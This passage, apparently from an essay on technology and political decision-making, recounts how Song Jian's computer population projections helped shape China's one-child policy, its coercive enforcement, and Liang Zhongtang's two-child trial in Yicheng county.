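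China's one-child policy shows how this can happen even without AI. Around 1980 Song Jian, a scientist who had worked on missile guidance, used one of the country's few powerful computers to calculate that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that his projections helped persuade the leadership to limit most families to one child. Social scientists who objected had no comparable computers and little prestige after the Cultural Revolution, which had badly damaged universities. Other scholars think the leaders had mostly decided already.

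Song's mathematics was explainable, since another specialist could have followed it. But the people who had to decide could not check it, and no outsider could force a public debate about its assumptions. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six to fewer than three during the 1970s, without a one-child limit.

China's government acted faster than any democracy could have. In September 1980 the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and in 1983 alone officials carried out about 20 million sterilisations, many by force. Villagers resisted so strongly that from 1984 many provinces let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl.

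In 1985 the demographer Liang Zhongtang got permission to test an alternative to the one-child policy in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. Couples there could have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Over the following years the county's population grew more slowly than China's. In a democracy an opposition party could have campaigned on that result, but China kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015.
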